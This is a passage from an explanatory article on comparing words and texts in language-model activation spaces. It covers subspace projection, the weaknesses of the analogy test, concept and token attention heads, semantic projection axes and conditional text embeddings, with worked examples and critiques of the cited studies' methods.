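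The two averages together accounted for at most about 40 per cent of the squared length of the sentence vectors in DeepSeek-V3's middle layers. Syntax had the larger share in the early layers and meaning in the middle ones. The remaining 60 per cent or more also affects the cosine between two sentence vectors, and may include parts of syntax and meaning that the averages missed.

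## Comparing words within one part of the activation space

A researcher who knows which directions in activation space encode meaning can compare words along those directions alone. Suppose that activations have four coordinates, where the first two encode the kind of thing a word names and the last two encode its spelling. "Boat" is (3, 1, 4, 0), "ship" is (3, 2, 0, 4) and "coat" is (−1, 3, 4, 0).

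| Pair | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine, kind only | Cosine, spelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat, ship | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0 |
| boat, coat | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

The nearest neighbour of "boat" is "coat" in the full space and "ship" in the two coordinates for kind. Keeping some directions and dropping the others is called projection onto a subspace. In a real model the useful directions rarely coincide with single coordinates. If the columns of a matrix U are r directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, Uᵀx lists the coordinates of x within the subspace, and the cosine there is

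cos_U(x, y) = (Uᵀx · Uᵀy) / (|Uᵀx| |Uᵀy|)

A high cosine in the subspace can only come from what those directions encode, so it supports a narrower claim than a high cosine in the full space does, for example that boats and ships are alike in kind. That claim also needs evidence that the directions encode kind and little else. Because the formula divides by the projected lengths, a word whose activation lies almost entirely outside the subspace still gets a cosine, which may be mostly noise. Reporting how much of each activation's length the projection keeps would help identify such cases.

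The 20 directions for word form in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B also formed a subspace, but in that case the researchers removed it and kept the rest.

### The analogy test

To find out whether a space or subspace encodes a particular relation, researchers often use pairs of words that are known to stand in that relation, such as countries and their capitals. The best-known test uses sums like

Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

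Suppose the vector for "Athens" is the sum of a part for capitals and a part for Greece, and the vector for "Greece" is the sum of a part for countries and the same Greek part. Subtracting "Greece" from "Athens" cancels the Greek part and leaves the difference between a capital and a country. Adding this difference to "China" gives the part for capitals plus the Chinese part, which is "Beijing". The result is exact only if the vectors represent the two aspects separately, so that "Beijing" shares the capital part with "Athens" and the Chinese part with "China".

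The four words then form a parallelogram. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed this model of analogy in 1973, and Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularized it in 2013 with word2vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. If a and a\* are the vectors for "Greece" and "Athens", and b and b\* are the vectors for "China" and "Beijing", the test computes b + a\* − a and checks whether b\* has the highest cosine similarity to the result among the candidates.

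### Right answers for the wrong reason

Most researchers don't allow a, a\* or b as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the effect of this rule on 14 kinds of analogy, using word2vec vectors and the whole vocabulary as candidates. When he allowed the input words, the nearest neighbour was b in 93 per cent of cases and a\* in another 5 per cent. For example, a sum meant to give "Beijing" would nearly always give "China" instead.

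The reason is visible in a short calculation. Let o₁ = a\* − a and o₂ = b\* − b be the two differences, or offsets, and suppose that all word vectors have length 1. The answer b\* beats b only if (b + o₁) · b\* is larger than (b + o₁) · b, which works out as

o₁ · o₂ > 1 − cos(b, b\*)

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) derive this condition in *Analogies minus analogy test*. The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o₂. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must therefore exceed 0.5, however close the two words in a pair are. Fournier and colleagues found that word2vec offsets for the same relation usually had small positive cosines, so b is usually the closer word.

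Excluding the input words creates another problem, because the right answer can then be returned just because it is close to b. Linzen measured this with a baseline that leaves out the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. In one of his three sets of vectors, the full method averaged 60 per cent accuracy and this baseline 24 per cent, but the baseline reached 70 per cent on plurals. Moving from b in the opposite direction should give a wrong answer, yet it gave the right one 45 per cent of the time on plurals. This can happen because the word nearest to "banana" tends to be "bananas", whether or not plurals share a consistent direction.

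He also reversed each problem. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but for well-known capitals, accuracy was 0.90 from capital to country and 0.53 from country to capital. For American cities, it fell from 0.69 (city to state) to 0.17 (state to city), probably because a state has many cities. Across the 14 categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the baseline that ignores the offset.

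The dot product between the sum and the right answer has three parts:

(b + o₁) · b\* = b · b\* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b

Only o₁ · o₂ measures whether the offsets agree. Fournier and colleagues averaged each part over 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each, and b · b\*, which measures how near the two words are, had the largest average. Nearness is relevant, because a capital should share something with its country, but it doesn't show by itself that the vectors encode which relation the two words have.

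Offsets can be similar even when the word pairs don't share a relation. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the offset from "France" to "Beijing" will resemble the offset from "China" to "Paris", although both pairings are wrong. Fournier and colleagues therefore compare the true pairs with shuffled ones, in which the capitals are reassigned among the countries. Their score is the probability that two true offsets are more similar than two shuffled offsets, so 0.5 means no difference. Several kinds of word vectors did encode regular relations by this stricter measure, so the faults lay largely in the test.

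A short list of candidates also makes the test easier. The standard set of well-known capitals has 506 problems (23 × 22), so it uses only 23 pairs, or 46 words. If these are the only candidates and "China" is excluded, "Beijing" is the only word left that is closely linked to China. "Shanghai", which might otherwise be chosen, isn't on the list.

### Relations that don't form parallelograms

Some relations may not correspond to an offset at all. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked 823 people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, such as "soldier" and "gun" compared with another pair naming a person and a tool. They excluded 158 people who failed attention checks, then compared the average ratings with the cosines between offsets in word2vec and GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors.

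Of the ten types of relation, the cosines agreed best with the ratings for roles in an action, such as a person and a tool. They did not agree at all for similar things ("car" and "auto"), contrasts ("old" and "young") and things that lack an attribute ("fire" and "cold"). Straight-line distance between offsets agreed better with the ratings for the last two types, but still only weakly.

A single offset can't represent being opposites in general. If the same offset v leads from "old" to "young" and from "young" back to "old", then v = −v, so v must be zero. A direction from old to young can still exist.

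People's judgments also depended on the order of presentation, much as Tversky found for countries. Order had a significant effect in 77 of 500 comparisons, where chance would give about 25. For example, the average rating was 4.76 out of 7 when "angry" and "smile" came before "exhausted" and "run", but only 2.36 when the pairs were reversed. Cosines between offsets can't reproduce this effect either. Chen and colleagues suggest that people think of a relation for the pair they see first and then look for it in the other.

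*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, still lists some of the same difficulties. It reports that the offset method becomes less accurate as the words in an analogy become less similar, and that models generally do worse on datasets with only relations of meaning than on those that include grammatical ones.

### Word length hiding an analogy

An analogy can also fail because the words differ in something irrelevant. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms among sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2b and at first found mostly noise. They then took word pairs with known relations and, in the model's earliest layer, subtracted one word's activations from the other's. The direction in which these differences varied most mainly followed the difference in length between the words' last tokens.

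"Bern" has seven fewer letters than "Switzerland", and "Beijing" has two more than "China". Suppose one coordinate is 1 higher for a capital than for its country, and another counts letters. The offsets from country to capital are then (1, −7) and (1, 2), which point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82. Without the letter count, both offsets are 1, and the analogy works.

To remove such distractors, Li and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis. For offsets grouped by relation, it looks for directions v that make

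(vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

large, where S_B describes how the averages of the groups differ and S_W how the offsets within each group differ. Word length varies a lot within the country–capital group, so the analysis gives it little weight. After the projection, offsets of the same relation lay much closer together and the parallelograms were clearer. Not all the distractors had a recognisable meaning.

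The method is fitted using the known relation of every pair, so it would separate the groups somewhat even in random data. Measuring how much of the structure was already there requires testing on pairs left out of the fit. The result also comes from an early layer, where the token itself has a strong influence, and word length may matter less in later layers. Later researchers have looked for subspaces in other ways, such as by using parts of the model that copy words.

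### Heads that copy meaning and heads that copy tokens

Some attention heads help a model repeat earlier text by carrying information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of these heads in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Token heads copy the next token literally, while concept heads copy a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens.

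To identify the heads, they gave the model a prompt containing a string of random tokens, then a name such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random string again. They replaced the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy. At the last token before the name should reappear, they then inserted the output that a single head had produced for the original prompt, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

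"Ax" is the second token of the name, so a head that raises its probability probably carries information about more than the next token. The head's concept score is this increase averaged over 1,024 names. For the token score, the researchers replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. The two scores didn't correlate.

Switching off the top concept heads made Llama-2-7b (2023) worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the top token heads were switched off instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads off, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and somewhat weaker for single-token words.

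In another test, the researchers moved the outputs of the concept heads from one translation prompt to another. When they put outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt for the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". The outputs therefore seem to carry a word's meaning without its form in any one language. The effect was strongest when they moved the outputs of about the top 80 heads.

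### From copying heads to a space for meaning

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used these heads to separate meaning from form in activations of Llama-2-7b. Each head has a matrix V, which extracts information from a token's activation, and a matrix O, which converts that information into the form the head adds to another token's activation. Applying the product OV to an activation x therefore gives what the head would copy from x if it attended only to that token.

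They added up these products for the 80 highest-scoring concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They built a second matrix from the top 80 token heads in the same way. If all 80 heads were in one layer, Lx would be the sum of what the heads copy from x. But the heads come from different layers, so adding their outputs together relies on a direction meaning roughly the same thing in each layer.

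L also stretches some directions more than others, so it isn't a strict projection. A dot product after the transformation is xᵀLᵀLy, which is a weighted dot product like the one Park and colleagues use, but with a different matrix in the middle. The weights come from how the model copies words, which gives a reason for choosing them that doesn't depend on analogies.

The test itself has four steps:

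1. Put a fixed phrase before each word, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals.
2. Take the activation of the word's last token at a chosen layer and multiply it by L.
3. Subtract and add the results, as in Athens − Greece + China.
4. Check whether the transformed vector for "Beijing" is the nearest neighbour of the sum, out of all the words in that task.

For analogies like this one, the concept matrix raised accuracy from 47 per cent with raw activations to 80 per cent. On capitals, this roughly matched the accuracy of the model's own answers when the prompt included five examples. Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that the token matrix reached about 80 per cent on verb forms such as "code" and "coding", compared with about 30 per cent for raw activations.

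The candidate answers were only the words in the task, which makes 80 per cent accuracy easier to reach than it would be with a whole vocabulary. But the candidates must have included the input words, since the wrong answers were often input words. The predicted vector therefore had to be closer to "Beijing" than to "China", which requires offsets with a cosine above about 0.5 (the same limit holds for straight-line distance). So the result is good evidence that the transformed offsets agree.

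The two matrices helped with different tasks:

| Task | Example | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Greece, Athens | Concept matrix |
| Male and female relatives | uncle, aunt | Concept matrix |
| Participles | code, coding | Token matrix |
| Third-person verbs | search, searches | Token matrix |
| Plural nouns | cow, cows | Either matrix |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | quick, quickly | Neither clearly better than the sum of all heads |
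| Opposites with a prefix | likely, unlikely | Neither |

The difference between nouns and verbs makes sense because "cows" means something different from "cow", while the ending of "searches" depends mostly on grammatical agreement. For adverbs and comparisons of adjectives, however, the results don't show that the chosen heads matter, because adding the matrices of all the model's heads worked as well or better.

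Without the opening phrase "You will have to pay in", analogies between countries and currencies were much less accurate, probably because a word like "real" is not obviously a currency on its own. Analogies for well-known capitals and nationalities were slightly more accurate without a phrase. A researcher who tries several phrases should report them all, since choosing the best one afterwards would inflate the accuracy.

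### How many directions the matrices need

The activations of Llama-2-7b have 4,096 coordinates. The product OV for one head can keep at most 128 directions, but 80 heads together can cover the whole space, and the summed matrices did. So at this stage there was no smaller subspace. Feucht and colleagues therefore wrote each matrix as a sum of separate directions, ordered by how strongly it stretches them:

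L = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each term measures an activation along v and writes the result along u. Keeping only the 256 strongest terms did not reduce accuracy on the analogy tasks tested. Those analogies therefore need at most a sixteenth of the directions, which supports calling the part that remains a subspace. It may not be the smallest subspace that works, or the only one.

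### Where the transformed activations fail

Feucht and colleagues were surprised that participles did worse than capitals, since participles seem simpler. The most common error they describe is the one Linzen found, where the nearest neighbour is one of the input words. This suggests that the offsets for these words still don't agree well enough after the transformation.

For opposites, they argue algebraically that the same offset cannot lead both from "possible" to "impossible" and back. This argument holds for their other list of antonyms, which has pairs such as "wish" and "regret" where either word could come first. It is less convincing for pairs like "likely" and "unlikely", where the word without the prefix always comes first. A single consistent offset for adding a negative prefix would be enough for those pairs, but the model apparently lacks one in these spaces.

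Relations that link many words to one answer are also difficult to capture with a single offset. If the same offset leads from "remember" to "R" and from "rabbit" to "R", then "remember" and "rabbit" must be at the same point. That is impossible in a space that distinguishes the two words, though it could happen in a subspace that encodes only first letters. The paper's introduction lists first letters among the successes of the token matrix, but an appendix uses a first-letter task to explain the failures.

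Feucht and colleagues show results at different layers, so the 80 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic if it comes from the best layer and that layer was chosen using the same words. They also didn't centre or standardise the raw activations they used for comparison. A few very large coordinates could be distorting the raw offsets, and the concept matrix might help partly by shrinking those coordinates.

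An analogy also compares differences between words, whereas the question about "boat" is about the words themselves. Concept heads copy the whole meaning of a word, so "boat" may be close to both "ship" and "water" in their subspace. The results suggest that a word's neighbours there are similar to it in meaning rather than spelling, but they don't show whether a neighbour is the same kind of thing or only occurs in the same situations.

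### Subspaces for particular tasks

In 2026, researchers looked for narrower subspaces, each tied to one task. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, tested six models of 6 to 32 billion parameters, released between 2021 and 2025. Each prompt gave five examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals or words with their antonyms, and asked for one more answer. They calculated the 30 directions along which the activations of all the tokens varied most, which accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variation.

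For each direction, they tried to predict the position of an answer from the positions of its question word and of the separator between them:

answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

For each model and task, Lee and Vijayan averaged R², the share of variation that this formula explained, over the three best combinations of layer and direction. These averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. When they shuffled the answers, R² was at most 0.02. They conclude that the models solve these tasks by simple vector algebra in a subspace.

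Token position could also explain a high R², and the shuffling doesn't rule this out. If one of the directions encodes how far into the prompt a token is, the third answer will have a similar value to the third question and the third separator, whatever the words mean, and R² will be high. Shuffling all the answers destroys this match as well as the match in meaning. A second control, which replaced answers with random line breaks and labels from the same prompt, has the same weakness. Swapping answers only between the same positions in different prompts would separate the two explanations.

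They also changed the final separator's activation along the three directions with the highest R², which usually changed the model's answer. In Gemma 3 (2025), however, the answer changed in only 9 per cent of trials on the task of matching products with companies. The intervention shows that the directions affect the output, but not that they encode a relation such as "capital of".

### A subspace for relations stated in the text

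Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied how Llama3-8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) represent relations that a text sets up. For example, in a story where Paul works as a writer and Bob works as a coach but hates being a guard, the model has to track who has which job and how he feels about it. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, looked for the directions in layer 15 that best predicted these two numbers, and found that two to five directions were enough.

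The researchers then used this subspace on new stories in which some relations had similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, while others expressed dislike. Within the subspace, the words for two jobs had a high cosine similarity if Bob's relation to them was similar. Random subspaces with the same number of directions gave a much less clear pattern. The order of the jobs can't fully explain this, because the groups changed when the researchers kept the same four jobs but varied which relations were alike. "Guard" and "student" can therefore be neighbours in this subspace because Bob dislikes being either, which isn't part of either word's usual meaning.

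The subspace didn't transfer equally well between subjects such as cities and occupations. Transfer improved when Dai and colleagues shifted the activations from one subject towards those of the other. But they calculated this shift separately for each combination of person and relation, using the numbers they were trying to predict, so transfer would have improved somewhat even if the two subspaces had little in common.

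### Controls for a claim about a subspace

A researcher can test whether a subspace matters by comparing it with random subspaces of the same size. If activations varied equally in all directions, cosines in a random subspace of 256 directions would typically differ from those in the full space by about 0.06 or less. Analogy accuracy in a random subspace should then be about the same as with the raw activations, so size alone would be unlikely to explain a rise from 47 to 80 per cent.

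In a random subspace of only two directions, the cosine between two words can take almost any value, so comparing the chosen subspace with one random subspace isn't enough. A researcher should draw perhaps a thousand random subspaces and count how many do as well as the chosen one.

For matrices built from attention heads, a fairer control is 80 heads chosen at random from the same layers. Feucht and colleagues instead used the sum of all heads. That comparison shows that not every combination works equally well, but not how often 80 random heads would do as well as the selected ones.

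The test should also use different words from those used to find the subspace. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear method can usually separate even two random groups of 200 words perfectly. Related words sometimes need to be held out together. If the test includes "Greece" and "Athens", neither should be used to find the subspace. In spelling tasks, variants such as "dance" and "danced" should also be held out together.

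The concept heads do well by this standard, because the researchers chose them by how they copy names and random text, without using the analogies. The layer and opening phrase should also be chosen using separate words.

Finally, the subspace should not capture aspects it isn't meant to capture. One way to test this is to repeat the crossed design inside it. In a subspace for meaning, the two senses of "bank" should be hardly closer than unrelated words, while "bank" and "lender" should stay close. If the subspace captured both meaning and form, that would suggest that the projection had improved the activations in general, for instance by removing a dominant direction. The concept and token matrices give different results for capitals and verb endings, which counts against this explanation, but noun plurals work in both matrices and so are not evidence against it.

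The same control can test finer distinctions within meaning. A subspace for category should place "boat" closer to "ship" than to "water", and a subspace for size should place a rowing boat near other things of its size, whatever their category. Concept heads copy meaning as a whole, so they can't provide either subspace, but a researcher can build a direction for size from opposite words such as "large" and "small".

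## Comparing items along an aspect named in advance

A researcher can compare animals by size alone by drawing a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and seeing where each animal's vector falls along it. She can compare texts by naming the aspect in the prompt, for instance by asking the model to describe each text's subject, and then comparing the resulting activations. Neither method needs a subspace built from attention heads or from long lists of known pairs, but the researcher must already know which aspect she wants to compare.

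### Placing words on a line

If x is the vector for a word, its position on the size line is

position(x) = x · (large − small) / |large − small|

Suppose "small" is (1, 1) and "large" is (4, 5). Their difference, (3, 4), has length 5. The table shows where three animals with invented vectors fall along this direction.

| Animal | Vector | Position on the size line | Cosine with "tiger" |
|---|---|---|---|
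| cat | (6, −2) | (18 − 8)/5 = 2 | 0.71 |
| tiger | (6, 3) | (18 + 12)/5 = 6 | 1 |
| horse | (1, 8) | (3 + 32)/5 = 7 | 0.55 |

By cosine, the tiger is more similar to the cat than to the horse. But on the size line, it is 1 away from the horse and 4 away from the cat. This second comparison uses the difference between positions instead of cosine, because any two numbers with the same sign have a cosine of 1.

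A vector that all words share does not change the order of the animals in this method. It cancels in the difference between "large" and "small", and it moves every animal along the line by the same amount. This no longer holds if the researcher also divides by the length of each word's vector, as some do. The positions then become 0.32, 0.89 and 0.87, and the tiger comes out larger than the horse.

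In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) named the method and tested it on GloVe vectors. They used nine categories (such as animals, clothing and cities) and 17 features (such as size, danger and cost). To make each line less dependent on one pair of words, they chose three words for each end (for size, "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny") and averaged the nine differences. For each combination of category and feature, 25 people rated the items from 0 to 100.

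Across 52 combinations, the median correlation between the items' positions on the line and their average ratings was 0.47. It was highest for first names by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities by cost (−0.15). For a typical combination, the line put 65 per cent of item pairs in the same order as the raters did, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the 31 combinations with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation only from 0.62 to 0.50, which suggests that the correlations did not come only from a few extreme items, such as whales and mice among the animals.

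Grand and colleagues also adjust the overall median to 0.61 to allow for disagreement among the raters, but this adjustment is too large. They divide by the agreement between one rater and the rest (a median of 0.76), even though they compared the positions with the average of about 25 raters, which is far more reliable than one person's ratings. If the raters' errors were independent, a perfect method could reach about 0.99, so the adjusted median should stay close to 0.47.

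### Thirty-two lines in Llama models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, applied the method to activations instead of fixed word vectors. They tested Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B (both 2024) and found similar results in two Qwen3 models (2025). The human ratings came from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales between opposites, such as "soft" and "hard". Each word had about 24 ratings per scale, and the study used 32 scales.

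To get a vector for each word, they put it into four prompts, such as "Tell me about …", and averaged the activations over all tokens and then over the prompts. They took these from layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one. For each scale they chose ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences:

axis = (1/10) × Σ (positive word − negative word)

The positions of the 360 words correlated with the human ratings on every scale. The weakest correlation was above 0.3 and the strongest was above 0.8. The correlations were slightly higher in the small model.

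These correlations don't show that each axis measures its own aspect. The axis from "cruel" to "kind" might measure only general goodness and still correlate with ratings of kindness, just as a score that measures only relatedness can correlate with ratings of similarity. A stricter test would check whether the kindness axis predicts ratings of kindness better than the goodness axis does, or whether it still correlates with them after controlling for goodness.

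### Why overlapping axes blur the answer

The worry about goodness is realistic because many of the axes point in similar directions. Let f and g be two axes of length 1 with a cosine of c. If two words differ only by δ along f, their positions on g will differ by cδ. For example, if the kindness and softness axes have a cosine of 0.3, two words that differ only by 10 along the kindness axis will appear 3 apart in softness. If two words are close on both axes, the researcher can't tell whether they share two aspects or only one that affects both positions.

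Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the first three principal components (the directions with the most variation) explained over 45 per cent of the variation among the 32 axes in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one. If the axes were all at right angles, three components would explain about 9 per cent. Counting the axes on which two words are similar would therefore count much of the same similarity several times.

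The researcher could make the axes independent by replacing g with g − cf, which is at right angles to f. But this may remove something that belongs to the concept. People who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind, and Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the cosines between axes in the model closely followed the correlations between people's survey ratings.

In an earlier study of the models' fixed input vectors, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) compared 28 axes in Gemma 3 12B (2025), using 301 of the same words. Many pairs of axes were almost at right angles, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the human scales.

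They also tried the whitening that Park and colleagues use to separate concepts, and it lowered the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlap is part of the meaning and that removing it distorts the concepts. This is plausible, but whitening can also amplify noise, which could explain some of the drop.

Overlap between two axes therefore reflects human concepts, at least in part, when people's ratings on the two scales overlap in the same way. If the axes have a high cosine but the ratings are unrelated, the overlap may come from the word lists used to build the axes. For example, the positive word in an antonym pair is often the more common one, so word frequency could push many axes in the same direction.

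A real overlap between two qualities still limits what a researcher can claim. If two words are both soft and kind, and people rarely separate the two qualities, she can say only that the words share a combination of them. To say that they share softness in particular, she needs words that have one quality without the other, as in a crossed design.

### Moving a word along one axis

Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether the overlap affects what a model produces. They asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard", and measured the probability of each answer. Then they moved the word's activation along a different axis, such as towards "beautiful", and measured the probabilities again. They changed the activation only at the word's own tokens, so the change could affect the answer only through how the model processed "piano".

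If w is the word's activation and f is the chosen axis with length 1, the new activation is

w′ = w + 0.33 |w| f

The word's position on another axis g then changes by 0.33 |w| c, where c is again the cosine between the axes. When c is 0.3, moving the word towards "beautiful" by a third of the activation's length also moves it towards "soft" by about a tenth of that length.

As this calculation predicts, moving a word along one axis had a larger effect on the model's answers about another axis when the two had a higher cosine. These side effects, which the study calls spillover, were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the intended effects. In the earlier experiment with input vectors, spillover reached an average of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest Gemma model.

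Another possible explanation for the spillover is that the model has learned that beautiful things tend to be soft, so when the researchers make "piano" more beautiful, later layers use that association to make it softer too. This would produce the same pattern, since the cosines follow human associations. A researcher could separate the two explanations by removing the part of the "beautiful" axis that points towards "soft" and repeating the test. If the spillover remained, the angle between the axes could not be the whole cause.

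### Overlap that changes with depth

How much two aspects overlap also depends on the layer. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied this with the first 50 chemical elements, whose properties are known exactly. They gave Llama models sentences such as "The atomic number of Mg is" in 11 different wordings. At each layer, they trained a linear probe for each attribute, including atomic number, atomic mass and group (the element's column in the periodic table). They then used cosine similarity to compare the probes' directions, which are much like axes made from antonyms.

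In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the cosines started high, probably because the prompts shared so many words. They then fell, rose again in the middle layers and fell once more in the later ones. Lei and Cooper conclude that the model stores related attributes in overlapping directions and separates them as it computes its answer. Some overlap is unavoidable, because atomic mass rises almost in step with atomic number and one direction could predict both. But that relationship is the same at every layer, so it can't explain why the overlap shrinks in the later layers.

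The paper treats any cosine outside ±0.036 as meaningful, because random directions in a space of this size rarely have cosines outside that range. This range is too narrow for the paper's probes. A linear probe of this type builds its direction from its training activations, which here differ mainly between 50 elements. If the directions effectively lay in a 50-dimensional space, the same calculation would give a range of about ±0.47. Probes trained on shuffled attribute values would provide a better comparison.

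In the early and middle layers, a probe could predict an element's group about as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about its group. In later layers, the prompts about atomic number became much less informative about group. Information about group also faded in later layers when the prompt was a question, since the next word is then a filler such as "The". Naming an aspect therefore seems to narrow the activation towards it, but mostly in later layers and when the answer comes next.

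### Texts compared under a stated condition

In conditional text similarity, people or models judge how alike two texts are in one named respect, called the condition. Ameet Deshpande and colleagues introduced the task in 2023 with a dataset of 18,908 examples. Each sentence pair appears with two conditions, one under which the sentences are similar and one under which they differ.

*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Yamada and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the problem with three reviews. One praises a camera, one complains about the pictures from a smartphone, and one calls a fish the best the writer has ever had. The camera review is closer to the smartphone review when compared by product, but closer to the fish review when compared by rating.

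A simplified calculation shows when a prompt can produce this switch. Suppose that each vector has two parts at right angles. The general part has length g and depends on what the text is mainly about, here electronics or food. The answer part has length a and depends on the condition. When the condition is the rating, the camera and smartphone reviews share only the general part, while the camera and fish reviews share only the answer part:

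cos(camera, smartphone) = g² / (g² + a²)

cos(camera, fish) = a² / (g² + a²)

| Condition | g | a | Camera and smartphone | Camera and fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product category | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating | 3 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Rating | 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

With g = 3 and a = 4, changing the condition reverses the ranking. With g = 4 and a = 3, the smartphone review stays closest even though the prompt is about the rating. The prompt works only if the answer part is larger than the general part, so several methods try to remove the general part.

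### PonTE and CASE

Yamada and Zhang's method, PonTE, uses an ordinary language model without further training. The prompt asks the model to express the text "in one word in terms of" the condition and ends with an opening quotation mark. The text's vector is the activation at that last token, from which the model would predict the word. Asking for one word raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.198 to 0.373 in Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024), on the data that Yamada and Zhang used to choose the prompt.

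One pair of sentences in the dataset describes a group of elephants walking and two elephants playing with water. On a scale of about 1 to 5, people rated the sentences' similarity as 5 for the animal and 1 for the physical actions. PonTE's cosines, converted to a similar scale, were 4.77 and 1.30.

When the prompt names no aspect, the vectors for Amazon reviews seem to reflect mainly how much the reviewer liked the product. Yamada and Zhang grouped the reviews by their vectors and scored how well the groups matched known labels, from 0 to 100. With a similar one-word prompt that named no aspect, the score was 30.8 for star ratings but only 9.4 for product categories. Naming the aspect raised these scores to 34.1 and 30.5. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since there were 5 ratings and 31 categories, but naming the aspect clearly added far more for categories.

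Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *CASE*, reverse the roles of the text and the condition. Instead of encoding the sentence, they encode the condition, for example "colour of the dress", with the sentence supplied as context. The sentence then affects the vector only through the model's attention, which should leave out much of its irrelevant content. They also subtract the vector for the condition alone, because "colour of the dress" contributes the same thing to both sentences. A small trained network T then transforms the result:

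CASE(s, c) = T(vector of c given s − vector of c alone)

Here s is the sentence and c is the condition. Training adjusts the network until the cosine between two such vectors is close to the dataset's rating.

| | PonTE | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | NV-Embed-v2 (2024), already trained to compare texts |
| Training on rated pairs | None, though ratings guided the choice of prompt | About 11,300 examples |
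| Test data | 4,732 examples with the original ratings | 851 examples with revised conditions and ratings |
| Rank correlation | 0.371 | 0.376 before training, 0.749 after |

The methods were tested on different data, so these figures don't show which is better. Earlier researchers found unclear conditions or inconsistent ratings in more than half of the original data they examined. The revised version was produced using language models, so a high score for CASE partly reflects agreement with other models, not only with people.

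The results within each study are more informative. With NV-Embed-v2, encoding the sentence gave a score of 0.221 and encoding the condition gave 0.339. Subtraction raised the second score to 0.376 but lowered the first to 0.170, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in all settings.

Training made by far the largest difference. For two sentences about women playing tennis in different-coloured dresses, it lowered the cosine for the colour of the dress from 0.48 to 0.25 and raised the cosine for the name of the game from 0.62 to 0.97. The original vectors must have contained much of the information about each aspect, although their cosines barely separated the two. The network might also have learned that certain conditions usually go with high ratings. Testing it with the right conditions but unrelated sentences would show how much of the score comes from that association.

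PonTE gives more direct evidence than CASE about an ordinary model's activations. CASE starts with a model already trained to compare texts and adds more training, so its results show what researchers can extract from the vectors rather than how the model arranges them by itself.

### A 2026 attempt to remove the general part

Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Focusing Condition*, found that the vectors from PonTE's prompt stay close to the vectors without a condition. On a set of tweets labelled by emotion, the average cosine between the two was 0.763. (Without the average for unrelated tweets, it is hard to say how close that is.)

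At one layer of the model, the method computes the attention heads' output for the last token twice, once normally and once with the condition hidden. It subtracts the second result from the first, rescales the difference and lets the model continue. In the earlier example, this should reduce g and leave a in place.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rank correlation on the conditional similarity task rose from 0.362 to 0.379, and the score for grouping tweets by emotion rose from 39.9 to 45.9. But the lower figure in each pair comes from Cheng and colleagues' rerun of PonTE. Yamada and Zhang had reported 0.371 and 45.9, so the improvement over the published results is small on the similarity task and zero on the tweets. Cheng and colleagues also selected the layer and scaling factor separately for each dataset, from 57 combinations, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

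### Signs of a wrong or vague axis

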